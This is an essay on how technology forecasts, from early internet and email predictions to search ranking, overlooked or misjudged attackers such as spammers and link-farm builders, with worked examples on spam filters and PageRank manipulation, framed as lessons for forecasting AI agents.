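# Why technology forecasts leave out attackers, and how AI safety forecasts can include them

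## What it means for a forecast to include an attacker

A technology forecast states what a technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it or what effects it will have by some date. In 2000, the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) forecast that the number of emails sent each day would rise from about 10 billion at the end of that year to 35 billion by 2005 (The Media Leader, *35bn Emails A Day By 2005, Says IDC*). IDC's research director Mark Levitt compared the growth to heavy rain, a blessing or a curse depending on how well people had prepared, and advised planning for access, routing, storage and scanning.

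These figures count messages without showing who would send them or how many the recipients would want. IDC's next forecast was more than 36 billion person-to-person emails on an average day in 2005, according to ClickZ's *More Mailboxes on the Way*. The Register's *Email churn surges into the tens of billions* (2001) added that the count left out automated mail. A company that bought mail servers based on either forecast had no estimate of how much server capacity spam (bulk email that the recipients never asked for) would use, or how much it would cost to keep spam out.

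Forecasters of new technologies usually picture customers who use the product for its intended purpose, and the people who use it to steal, deceive or disrupt turn up afterwards. Williams, Axon and colleagues (2018) write in *Future Scenarios and Challenges for Security and Privacy* that even the internet "was not predicted to face malicious intent". A recent example concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision. In IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), Rick Villars projected more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, forty times the number in 2025, carrying out over 217 billion actions a day. Perilli presented the same projection in *Preparing for the Agent Economy* in April 2026. The totals do not separate an agent that books its owner's travel from one that a thief runs or has hijacked.

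### The basic terms

The definition of technology forecasting in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) covers the invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion of a machine, material, technique or process "serving some useful purpose". This wording does not rule out attackers, since a program that guesses bank passwords is useful to a thief, but a forecaster who reads "useful" will probably think of a customer. Military forecasters are an exception. The National Research Council explains that US defence officials commissioned the study after opponents had surprised American forces with technologies that few people associated with weapons.

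A capability forecast is narrower because it predicts only what AI systems will be able to do, not what people will do with them. For example, a capability forecast might say that AI systems will be able to run a telephone scam from first call to payment by a certain year. Predicting that losses from telephone scams will double by the same year is a forecast of effects, and it also requires assumptions about what thieves and banks will do.

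An attacker is a person, group or AI system that uses or manipulates a technology against the interests of its users, its owners or the public. An attacker might use email as designed to send fraudulent messages, or manipulate a spam filter by corrupting the data it learns from. The US Department of Homeland Security uses the word "adversary" in its glossary of risk terms, and includes those who intend harm but lack the capability to cause it (DHS, 2010). Such people matter to forecasters because a new technology may give them that capability.

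Adaptation is a change of method by an attacker or defender in response to what the other side does. DHS calls the attacker's version threat shifting: the attacker can wait, pick a less protected target, bring more resources, or change the weapon or the route. These changes often disadvantage the attacker. Preparing for longer increases exposure to surveillance, and a less protected target may be less valuable, so a defence that only displaces an attack can still be worth having. DHS notes that such a defence can also backfire by steering the attacker towards an attack that is more likely to succeed.

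A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what obstacles they face. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines it more briefly as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities. A forecaster also needs to know the obstacles, because an attack that is possible and attractive may still fail or take too much money or effort.

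### Accidents and attackers

Engineers can use a century of tide records to work out how often the water will rise above a given height, and build a sea wall accordingly. Raising one stretch of the wall does not make the next storm more likely to strike another. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes the analysis of natural hazards as reasonably mature, with historical data and physical models to draw on. DHS calls such risks non-adaptive. Adaptive risks come from people, who can change their behaviour in response to whatever protection they meet.

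Including an attacker also changes how risk is calculated. Analysts commonly multiply the likelihood of an event by its consequences, treating the two as independent. The likelihood of a storm doesn't depend on the value of the houses behind a sea wall, but DHS points out that when people choose whether to cause an event, its likelihood may depend on its consequences. For example, the amount of money in a vault has some effect on how many people try to rob it.

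Schneier (2003) uses the computer scientist Ross Anderson's phrase "Murphy versus Satan" to distinguish things that go wrong at random from things that somebody makes go wrong at the worst possible time. He attributes the difference to "intent, intelligence, and control". A town can work out how many fire stations it needs for fires that start by chance, but an arsonist can set off more alarms than those stations can answer.

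A worked example from the DHS glossary shows how much this can matter. Guards fail to stop an attack one time in ten, and security equipment fails three times in ten. If the two failures are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Independence is a fair assumption when the failures are random, but an attacker can cause a failure deliberately. Schneier recalls asking a colleague, who was confident in his company's network security centre, what would happen if an intruder phoned in a bomb threat to the building before attacking the network. The colleague had not thought of that. If the attacker in the DHS example first gets the guards out of the building, only the equipment is left to stop the attack, and the chance of success rises from 3 per cent to 30 per cent, even though the guards and equipment are as reliable as before.

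Test results have the same limitation. Suppose one input in ten million makes a program fail. A million random test inputs have roughly a one in ten chance of including it, and honest users will encounter it so rarely that few will complain. But an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. The owners may have an accurate record of a million clean tests, but they can't learn from it how hard the bad input is for an attacker to find.

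Some safety engineers think the contrast is overdrawn. Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell, in a message quoted in Johnson's *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (2016), argued that nature can produce anything the worst human attacker could when engineers must hold failure rates to around one in ten million or lower. If he is right, a system correctly designed for safety would already handle the attacks that affect safety. Driscoll made an exception for coordinated attacks on independent components, as in the case of the guards and the equipment. His argument also assumes that engineers have designed for the worst fault that could happen. Makers of ordinary commercial software seldom work to that standard, and a system that has survived past faults doesn't necessarily meet it.

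The difference between an attack and an accident matters less once the harm has occurred. Schneier observes that an emergency room treats a stab wound the same way whether a mugger or a slip in the kitchen caused it. A forecaster can therefore use accidents to estimate how bad an attack would be, but not how often attacks will happen. Investigators still need to know the cause. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of actions, separates failures caused by incomplete data or unsuitable objectives from failures that somebody causes by manipulating data or observations.

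Attackers can make trend forecasts unreliable for a related reason. Many machine-learning methods rely on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that the data a system meets in use will resemble the data it learned from. They note that an attacker with some control over the data can easily break this assumption. A forecaster who extends a curve makes much the same assumption about the coming years. The National Research Council warns in its forecasting study that extrapolation becomes less dependable when the forces behind a trend change substantially. Growth in a technology's use may itself cause such a change by attracting attackers, since more users mean more to steal.

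### No attacker, a fixed attacker, a fixed defender

Suppose an app lets people pay their friends by phone. If everyone were honest, it would have 5 million users at the end of year 1, and 20, 50, 80, 95 and 100 million at the end of years 2 to 6. Thieves take little interest at first. By the start of year 4 the app has 50 million users, enough to make it profitable to pose as someone's friend and ask for money, and some users quit because of these scams during the year. Suppose also that new users keep joining at the rate they would if everyone were honest, that those who leave never return, and that each year's departures are counted at the end of the year. The table gives users in millions.

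| Forecast | Share leaving in years 4, 5 and 6 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | none | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Fixed attacker | 5%, 5%, 5% | 50 | 76 | 86 | 87 |
| Fixed defender | 5%, 20%, 40% | 50 | 76 | 73 | 47 |
| Both sides adapt | 5%, 20%, 10% | 50 | 76 | 73 | 70 |

The bottom row shows what happens in the example. A forecaster who leaves out attackers predicts 100 million users in year 6, which is 30 million too high.

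A fixed-attacker forecast includes attackers but assumes that they keep their present methods and targets. Here the forecaster sees 5 per cent of users leave in year 4, carries that rate forward and arrives at 87 million. But in year 5 the thieves stop posing as friends from new accounts and start taking over the friends' real ones, and 20 per cent leave. IDC (2007) found a real example: spam was "growing faster than expected", partly because image messages were getting past the filters. Analysts can make the same mistake when they estimate how much a defence helps by assuming that attackers would behave the same without it. DHS cautions that, for crime and terrorism, this gives a poor approximation of the real risk.

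In a fixed-defender forecast, attackers improve while defenders do nothing new. The forecaster sees departures jump from 5 to 20 per cent, expects 40 per cent next and predicts a collapse to 47 million. But the company starts holding unusual payments for a day, and departures fall to 10 per cent. A habit among security engineers can encourage this error. Barreno and colleagues follow what they describe as common practice in their field, which is to overestimate the attacker's capabilities rather than underestimate them. That is prudent for someone designing a filter, who ends up with one somewhat stronger than necessary. But a forecaster who does the same gives decision makers an estimate that is predictably too pessimistic.

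With these numbers, the fixed-defender forecast misses by 23 million, a little less than the forecast with no attacker. With other numbers, the order could reverse. If the company had stopped the fraud completely in year 6, it would have had 78 million users. The forecast with no attacker would then have been 22 million too high, and the fixed-defender forecast 31 million too low. So adding an attacker to a forecast does not by itself make it more accurate. Past data can't show in time which forecast is better, because all four rows are identical up to year 3. The user count also leaves out some of the damage, such as the day that honest customers now wait for some payments and the cost of the fraud department.

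### Attackers overlooked and attackers judged manageable

A forecaster who never thought about attackers may publish the same curve as one who thought about them and expects defenders to cope. Forecasts of the second kind are common. IDC (2005) expected more than 33 billion of the nearly 84 billion emails sent daily in 2006 to be spam, and Levitt still described email's reputation as "bruised, but intact". The Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) forecasts growth from about 361 billion emails a day in 2024 to 424 billion in 2028. It calls anti-spam technology highly effective and adds that vendors must continually update it against the latest forms of spam, which amounts to forecasting that both sides will adapt. Another literature starts from the threats. Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 predictions about security and privacy and distilled them into ten scenarios.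 In one, government hacking tools leak to criminals, and in another, companies invest more in resilience.

If a forecaster overlooked attackers, we should ask whether anyone at the time could have named a person with a motive and the means to attack. The forecast may still come true, but the forecaster deserves no credit for the part that attackers might have upset. A forecaster who judged attackers manageable has made a claim about how well defence will keep up. Testing it means asking which defences the forecaster relied on, who was to pay for them, and what would have shown that they were failing. The claim allowed for attacks, so attacks alone do not refute it. If defence cost several times what the forecaster expected, steady growth in users does not fully vindicate the claim.

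Published summaries often leave it unclear whether a forecast includes attackers. IDC's article on AI agents lists limited vetting, missing guardrails and poor insight into long-term costs as major risks. The article mentions no attacker, so the guardrails could be meant to stop thieves or only to keep agents from making expensive mistakes. Anyone planning for misuse should assume that its forecast of a billion agents leaves attackers out.

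## Email and the early internet: what forecasts said before spam and malware

We can't yet compare IDC's forecast of a billion AI agents with what attackers will do, but we can compare forecasts about early computer networks with what happened. Clark, Field and Richards (2010), in *Computer networks and the Internet*, reviewed predictions from 1945 to 1994 and found the tone of the early observers "very positive, and perhaps narrow". David Clark had helped to design the internet, and the review includes his own work among the omissions.

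### Forecasts from 1945 to 1994

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, a machine perhaps shaped like a desk, in which a researcher would store documents and link them together. His account was entirely positive, and he had little reason to worry about abuse, because one Memex could not be connected to another and a thief would have had to break into the office. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote a report for the US Air Force on how computers could improve human thinking. He too saw only benefits, and he did not discuss several people working together through computers until page 105 of 132.

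The idea of linking distant computers took hold in the mid-1960s. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, was one of the inventors of packet switching, which cuts messages into small blocks and sends each one separately through a network. By 1965 he expected people to use networks for shop payments, database queries, remote control of machines and online betting. Two of these uses involve money, but Clark and colleagues find nothing about risk in his vision.

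Lawrence Roberts planned the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network that grew into the internet. In 1967 he listed five uses for it, including a message service, which he called "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Users took to email as soon as they had it. Myer and Dodds (1976), in *Notes on the Development of Message Technology*, saw "enormous potential" for it in every part of society. Roberts had expected little legitimate use of email, which probably also kept him from thinking about its abuse.

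In 1968, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who both worked on computing at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, published the most detailed forecast. They predicted that people would link their files instead of posting letters, make few purely business trips, and subscribe to services such as investment guidance and tax advice. They expected people to be happier online because they would choose company by shared interests. They thought the effect on society would be good or bad depending mainly on whether being online became a right or a privilege.

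Licklider and Taylor said security and privacy were starting to get the attention they deserved. They wanted each user to decide who could read, change or run each personal file. These permissions would keep out snoops but would not stop an authorised user from sending fraudulent investment guidance to a thousand people. They also expected the cost of computer processing to fall by almost nine-tenths in six years. They treated this as good news for honest users and did not discuss how cheap messages would help people who sent unwanted ones.

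The engineers who built the internet in the 1970s wrote mainly about technical problems. But in their 1974 paper on how to connect different networks, Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn noted that networks with different owners would need some way of accounting for traffic. According to Clark and colleagues, the internet's developers ignored the idea for perhaps 20 years. Accounting might have put a price on bulk mail, though nothing in the review suggests that Cerf and Kahn had this in mind.

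In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council enthusiastically endorsed plans to expand NSFNET, a network for universities. Clark and colleagues find little caution in its report beyond a concern that the network should be easy to use. This matches the National Academies' executive summary, which describes researchers as wanting a stable, predictable network that performed well and required no expertise. But an appendix to the report, *OSTP Proposals for a National Research Network*, reprints proposals in which the White House science office called computer and network security "an important issue". FCCSET (1987), a federal council on science policy, had also made security one of six topics at a planning workshop. So the planners had thought about security, but it had little effect on their predictions of what the network would do for its users.

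The council's next report on networks, in 1994, covered access, privacy, free speech, intellectual property and investment. The list of issues in Clark and colleagues doesn't mention spam or fraud, but it is too short to prove that the full report left them out. By then some futurists had begun to include attackers. In 1993 Alvin Toffler told Wired magazine to think of drug traffickers and of "the very, very smart hacker sitting in Tehran". A year earlier R. U. Sirius, a magazine editor, had expected corporations to play commercials through people's brain implants 20 per cent of the time.

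### Those who warned early

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, designed a network with an attacker in mind. It could survive a nuclear strike because it had no centre to destroy. Baran also considered how the Soviet Union would respond, and wanted to reveal the design so that its leaders would understand that the United States could still retaliate, and so that they could build a similar network themselves.

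Baran's attacker, however, wanted to destroy the network, not use it. In a talk around December 1966, he described shopping by television. A customer would pick out two drills in a virtual department store and call up a consumer group's evaluation of them. The part of the talk he later recalled did not include anyone opening a fake store or tampering with the evaluation.

In April 1967, two years before the ARPANET started working, his colleague Willis Ware told a conference to expect deliberate break-ins to shared computers, including those that held no military secrets (Ware, 1967, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*). He had no count of such attacks, and assumed that the problem existed "at least in principle if not in fact". An operator might replace the program that supervised the machine with a rigged one, a maintenance engineer might rewire the hardware, an outsider might tap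 the lines, and an ingenious user might work out how the software was built and quietly change it. Companies that shared a commercial network might not be subject to common rules and penalties, as military users were, so its designers could not count on the good will of users.

Ware also suggested how to estimate the danger. In his account, the value of information to an outsider determines how much the outsider will spend to get it, and its value to the owner determines how much the owner will spend to protect it. He thought people might play out this "game-like situation" to find a sensible level of protection. He expected the incentive to break in to grow as private information accumulated in computer files, and he asked whether foreign governments would one day target commercial networks. This comes close to a full threat model, but nearly all of Ware's attackers want to obtain information,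 while spammers want to show it to people who don't want to see it.

Later in 1967 the Defense Department asked ARPA to form a task force on the subject, and Ware became its chairman. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force judged that existing technology could protect a closed system, where vetted users worked at guarded terminals over protected lines, but not a system with unvetted users, unguarded terminals and unprotected lines. The public internet of the 1990s was much like the second kind. The task force wanted development of shared computers to continue, and it asked the department to relax a ban on them in classified work so that people could gain experience.

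Some of the optimists took part in this work. ARPA gave Robert Taylor the job of setting up the task force the year before he and Licklider published their forecast. Lawrence Roberts later took Taylor's place on the steering group, and Jerome Saltzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sat on the technical panel. In 1985 Saltzer, Clark and others published a paper on connecting desktop computers to the internet. By Clark's account, they stuck to technical issues and passed up the chance to discuss the larger implications. The Defense Department classified the task force's 1970 report as confidential, which must have limited its readership, but these men already knew its contents.

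In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Jon Postel (1975) pointed out that a computer on the ARPANET could not refuse messages from a particular sender. It had to read everything that arrived, so one faulty machine could swamp it and slow down the network. Postel proposed that each computer count the unwanted messages from each source and, if the count passed a threshold, ask the network to refuse that source. The small machines that linked computers to the network would then discard the messages, either at the receiving end or, to save traffic, at the sending end.

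In a reader's comment on Falk (2008), an article about Postel's influence, Brett Watson wrote that he thought Postel's note foreshadowed the denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer so that it can't serve its users. He pointed out that the note wasn't about advertisements, or even email, despite its title. Postel's bad sender was a machine that had broken down or was "simply annoying", and it had no reason to change its behaviour to avoid a block. Spammers do, and because they can send from hijacked computers, a list of past senders won't stop them for long.

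### The worm and the mass mailings

In 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed an advertisement to several hundred ARPANET users, and many of them complained. The Defense Department controlled access to the network, so a complaint could still have some effect.

Ten years later, in November 1988, Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Clark and colleagues call it the first major denial-of-service attack across the internet. American breakfast television reported it the next morning. Newspapers had published very few articles about the internet until then, so many people first heard of it through news of the attack. Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news arrived, and HSToday's *A Flaw In the Design* traces his recognition of the internet's dark side to that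 moment.

Commercial spam became a public issue in 1994. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for the US green card lottery on more than 5,500 message boards on Usenet, a discussion network. When users objected, the pair published a book arguing that online communities had no legal power to stop them. In 1995 the US government handed NSFNET's infrastructure to private companies and lifted its ban on commercial activity.

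*Viruses, Security Issues Undermine Internet* (Cha, 2005) reports that the number of internet users then rose from 45 million in 1995 to more than 429 million in 2000. A security centre at Carnegie Mellon University logged 171 new software vulnerabilities in 1995, 1,090 in 2000 and 3,780 in 2004. Part of that rise must be due to more software being in use and more people looking for flaws. The optimists had been right that networks would spread far beyond the laboratory, but as the networks spread, it became harder for anyone to control who joined them.

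### What the designers remember

Ware insisted in 1967 that a computer must establish whom it is dealing with, and Postel wanted a way to refuse annoying senders. Paul Vixie, who worked on the internet's domain name system, therefore overstates when he recalls in Axios' *We built the internet to be insecure* (2018) that no one imagined a person would lie in the "from" field of an email or send mail the recipient didn't want. His recollection better describes the early users, who were academics and military contractors. Daniel Lynch, another early engineer, told Cha that "we were all pals". Only several hundred people could use the first version of the network, and most of them knew each other.

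Clark gave a different account in *Net of Insecurity* (Timberg, 2015), telling The Washington Post that the founders knew about "untrustworthy people" and "thought we could exclude them". If he is right, the designers did have a defence, controlling who could join, and it worked tolerably well while the government decided who could connect. But it was incompatible with Licklider and Taylor's forecast, because they wanted access to become a right, and a network that everyone has a right to join can't rely on keeping untrustworthy people out.

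Cerf has given several reasons for leaving encryption out of the original design. One was haste. After five years of work he wanted to get the network built and tested, he says in the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*. A longer extract in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* includes his remark that pausing to add public-key cryptography would not have helped his "sense of urgency". (Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages, and prove who wrote them, without first sharing a secret key.)

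Secrecy was another reason. Cerf began working on a secure internet with the US National Security Agency in 1975, but the necessary equipment was classified, as he explains in Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*. Cloudmark's *“Father of the Internet” wasn’t thinking about attacks* reports a talk in which he said he had assumed that military users would encrypt all their links. In eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014), he recalls that the original plan was for each computer to defend itself and check whom it was communicating with. These explanations are compatible, but Cerf gave them decades later, when the outcome was known. Encryption could have protected messages from eavesdroppers and made senders harder to forge, but it would not have stopped a spammer from writing to a million people under a real name.

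Dave Crocker, who helped to develop modern email, says we don't know how to solve these problems today, so the idea that people could have solved them 30 or 40 years ago is "silly" (Washington Post series, quoted in CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity*). In *Why is there (still) spam...?*, Crocker (2025) adds that people could always put any name they liked in the "from" field. A small, closed community found it easier to hold them to account.

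Crocker also remembers an early attempt to control senders. When he worked at RAND in the late 1970s, the institute vetted every document that left the building to protect its reputation, and wanted to vet email too. The engineers persuaded it to accept a copy of each outgoing message instead, but RAND switched the copying off within days.

A forecaster can warn of a problem without knowing how to solve it. Crocker argues convincingly that foresight would not have prevented spam, but a warning might have persuaded designers to leave room for later defences. How much that would have helped depends on how hard it is to add security later. Cerf calls security "retrofittable", while Axios reports that by the time the internet's openness stopped making sense, its growth had made basic services hard to change. Email partly supports both views. Engineers did add ways to verify senders, but Cha wrote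 in 2005, some 30 years after Postel's note, that such checks were only beginning to become available.

### Forecasts that spam would vanish, or take over

By 2004, no one forecasting the future of email could overlook spam. Some forecasters overestimated what defenders would achieve against it, and others underestimated it.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, told the World Economic Forum in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. According to CNNMoney, he said filters would catch unwanted messages, senders would have to solve puzzles to prove they were human, and senders would pay a fine when recipients rejected their mail. In December 2013, the firm Greenview Data still counted 68 per cent of incoming email as spam.

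The defences Gates named fell short. Companies improved their filters, but spammers could rewrite their messages to get past them. Payment would have required honest senders to cooperate, and *Issues in Science and Technology* attributes the failure of his "postage" proposal to the belief that internet access should be completely free. Gates came close to a fixed-attacker forecast, because he counted the new defences without allowing for how spammers would respond.

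In December 2004, the security journalist Larry Seltzer made the opposite mistake in *Will 2005 Bring a Safer Internet?* (Seltzer, 2004). He noted that spam had risen from about half of all email to 75 per cent or more within a year, so the share of wanted mail had halved from 50 to 25 per cent. He assumed that it would halve again, which put spam at 87.5 per cent by the end of 2005. He thought that email was nearing the point where people would start to give it up, and that more and more spam would get through however good the filters were.

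The last step does not follow from his numbers. When spam is 75 per cent of email, three spam messages arrive for every wanted one, and at 87.5 per cent, seven do. If a filter misses 5 per cent of spam, the user sees 15 spam messages for every 100 wanted ones at the lower share and 35 at the higher. But if the filter's miss rate falls to about 2 per cent as spam grows, the user still sees about 15. The forecast that people would leave email needed an estimate of how fast filters would improve as well as how fast spam would grow.

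Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and security expert, had reasoned similarly in a 1995 Newsweek article. He argued that online shopping would fail partly because there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet. This described 1995 reasonably well, but Stoll treated it as permanent. His main argument was that shoppers needed salespeople, so his forecast would probably have been wrong even if he had expected payments to become safer.

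In Microsoft's *Predicting the future of abuse*, Terry Zink, who worked on the company's spam filters, checked his own forecast. In 2008 and 2009, when he put spam at 97 per cent of email, he had expected it to remain a huge problem for years. A few years later the share was 68 per cent. The ratio of spam to wanted messages had fallen from about 32 to one to about two to one. The number of spam messages had also fallen, even as Microsoft gained customers and the volume of legitimate mail rose.

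Zink's starting figure deserves some caution because it came from his own writing. He took the 97 per cent from Wikipedia, which cited the BBC, which cited a Microsoft report, in which an executive had quoted a passage by Zink. He was partly right, since mail that is two-thirds spam is still a problem for whoever runs the servers. In the same post, he recalled that IBM had predicted the end of spam by 2016, a forecast that was no more accurate than Gates's.

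### How defenders contained spam

Defenders contained spam by checking a message's content, its sender's past behaviour, and whether the sender was who they claimed to be.

A statistical filter classifies messages by their content. It is trained on mail that people have already sorted, by counting how often each token, usually a word, appears in spam and in wanted mail. Suppose "refinancing" appears in 2 per cent of spam and 0.02 per cent of wanted mail. If the two kinds of mail are equally common, a message with this word is 100 times as likely to be spam as not. If the message also contains a colleague's name, which is 50 times as common in wanted mail, and the filter treats the words as independent, the odds that it is spam fall to two to one. A filter set to block only mail that is very likely to be spam will deliver it. Spammers can exploit this by misspelling suspicious words, adding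 words common in wanted mail or, as IDC noticed in 2007, putting the text in an image, and the filter must then be trained on new examples.

Brunton recounts in *Spam* that researchers found it hard to measure how well spam filters worked, because they needed samples of wanted mail as well as spam, and most people's mail is private. Some used messages from a discussion list for linguists, but the topics were so narrow that filters looked better than they were. A larger sample became available in 2003, when a US regulator published the internal email of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The sample contained 619,446 messages from 158 users, and about 200,000 remained after researchers removed duplicates and other clutter.

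Even then, two of the researchers struggled to decide which messages were spam. Enron's staff exchanged stock tips, betting pools and religious mailings that would have been junk in a computer scientist's inbox. Earlier work had found that results varied more between users than between filtering methods. A forecaster who reads that a filter catches 99 per cent of spam should therefore ask whose mail the researchers tested it on.

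Sender reputation builds on Postel's idea of counting unwanted messages by source. Mail providers record how much spam comes from each internet address or domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) and block or delay mail from those with bad records. Senders with good records get what Falk calls "a liberal receiving policy", which lets their messages reach the inbox. A spammer can switch to a new address or hijack a computer with a good record, but both take effort.

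A sender's reputation is of little use if spammers can forge the sender's name, and authentication makes that harder. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, or adds a digital signature that the recipient's provider can check. Seltzer called authentication "the last great hope to save e-mail", and correctly expected that providers would need more than a year before they could reject unauthenticated mail. Authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether the sender is honest, since a spammer can also register a domain and authenticate it. In 2025 Crocker still found authentication too hard to use on the open internet, and he argued that technology can't prevent crime.

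Legislation seems to have contributed less. In 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which banned deceptive subject lines and required advertisers to let recipients opt out. The technology company MX Logic reported that 97 per cent of spam violated the act in 2004, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and the internet provider AOL saw 10 per cent more spam from overseas. Zink's figures show that spam later declined, but they don't separate the effects of filters, reputation, authentication and police work.

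The most recent estimate, also in Issues in Science and Technology, is about 160 billion spam emails a day, or nearly half of all email. This is plausible, since 160 billion is about 44 per cent of the 361 billion daily emails that the Radicati Group estimated for 2024. The table includes it with the earlier figures.

| Source of figure | Period | Spam share of email | Spam per wanted message |
|---|---|---|---|
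| Seltzer | late 2004 | 75% or more | 3 or more |
| Microsoft | 2008–2009 | 97% | about 32 |
| Microsoft | a few years later | 68% | about 2 |
| Greenview Data, in CNNMoney | December 2013 | 68% | about 2 |
| Issues in Science and Technology | mid-2020s | nearly half | just under 1 |

These figures give only a rough trend, because the sources counted different mail. IDC's 2005 forecast implied a spam share of about 40 per cent for 2006, far below what Seltzer was reporting in late 2004. The figures also measure mail sent, including spam that filters remove before users see it. Most people kept using email, while providers kept paying to process and discard spam. Email counts also exclude spam that has moved to text messages, social media and search engines.

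## Search ranking: a claim of near immunity and the link farms that followed

Spammers can reach people without writing to them, by getting a website to the top of a search engine's results. *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, by Spirin and Han, cites research in which users looked only at the first page of results for 85 per cent of queries and mostly clicked on the first three to five links.

Early search engines ranked pages largely by their words. A common formula multiplies a search term's frequency on a page by its rarity across documents. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, gives an example in which "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, a frequency of 0.2. The word appears in 4 of 40 documents, a rarity of 10, so the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the page's owner adds "apple" 30 more times, the frequency rises to 36 in 60 and the score to 6, though the page is no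 more useful. This trick, called keyword stuffing, is almost as old as search engines. Spammers often hid the extra words by making them the same colour as the background.

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the Stanford students who founded Google, described a search engine that used the links between pages as well as their text. They knew about attackers, and complained in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that people abused any text that readers couldn't see and that numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. *Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) traces two terms for this practice, "search engine persuasion" and "web spamming", to papers from 1997 and 1998.

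### How PageRank works

Brin and Page's method, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation. A link counts for more if it comes from an important page, and for less if that page links to many others.

Imagine a surfer who clicks through the web at random. At each page, the surfer follows one of its links with probability *a*, usually set to 0.85. With the remaining probability of 0.15, the surfer gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank measures how often the surfer visits it. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

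PR(A) = (1 − a) + a × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

On this scale the average page scores 1, as long as every page has at least one link. (Brin and Page write *d* for *a*. Their text describes *d* as the probability of a jump, but in their formula the jump probability is 1 − *d*.)

Suppose two pages link to page A. One has a score of 6 and three outgoing links, so it contributes 2. The other has a score of 1 and two outgoing links, so it contributes 0.5. Page A then scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 2.5, or about 2.3. Each score depends on others, so the computer starts by giving every page the same score and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores barely change. Brin and Page could compute the scores for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

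Every page gets 0.15 from the random jumps, even if no one links to it. Someone who makes thousands of pages can collect this small amount thousands of times.

### What the 1998 paper claimed

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), by Page, Brin, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, calls personalised versions of PageRank "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests" (section 6.1). In these versions, the surfer jumps only to one page or a few pages chosen for a particular user. For a commercial site to score well, its owner would have to get a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones. At worst, the owner could buy advertisements on important sites, but the four researchers expected the cost to keep this under control.

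The claim did not cover the ordinary version, in which the surfer can jump to any page. The same passage discusses a compromise in which the surfer jumps to the root page, or top page, of every web server. The researchers admitted that people could manipulate this version by setting up many servers that all pointed to one site. Brin and Page were just as careful in their other paper, where they wrote that personalisation "can make it nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately.

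The forecast did take attackers into account. The paper identified them, described two of their methods and stated which version of the system would resist them. But it gave no figure for the price of a link or the value of a high ranking, so readers could not tell from it how far link prices could fall before the defence failed.

### A link farm, worked out

A link farm is a group of pages that a spammer creates to raise the score of one target page. Suppose a search engine uses the ordinary version of PageRank and a spammer makes *k* supporting pages. Each links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them and nothing else. Let *S* be the score of each supporting page and *T* the score of the target.

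Each supporter gets its 0.15 from random jumps plus an equal share of what the target passes on:

S = (1 − a) + aT/k

The target gets its own 0.15 plus everything that the supporters pass on:

T = (1 − a) + akS

Putting the first equation into the second gives T = (1 − a)(1 + ak) + a²T. Since 1 − a² equals (1 − a)(1 + a), this simplifies to

T = (1 + ak)/(1 + a)

With *a* = 0.85 and a thousand supporters, the target's score is 851/1.85, or 460, times the average page's. The target links back to its supporters, which keeps the surfer circulating inside the farm. If it linked to outside pages instead, it would score only about 128 times the average.

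*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) derives the same formula and proves that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. It also shows that spammers can gain by cooperating. If two spammers, each with a thousand supporting pages, link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the supporting pages, both targets' scores rise from 460 to 851.

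A table in the 1998 paper gives the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, a score of about 10,700 in 1996. To match it, a spammer would need about 23,300 supporters, roughly a thousandth of the 24 million pages in the first version of Google.

The simplified calculation assumes that the search engine finds all the farm's pages and treats them as genuine, that every page on the web contains a link, and that no outside page links to the farm. It also assumes that the farm is too small compared with the web for its pages to change the average noticeably. A farm with the W3C's score still wouldn't necessarily have taken the top position for a search, because Google also used words to judge whether a page was relevant.

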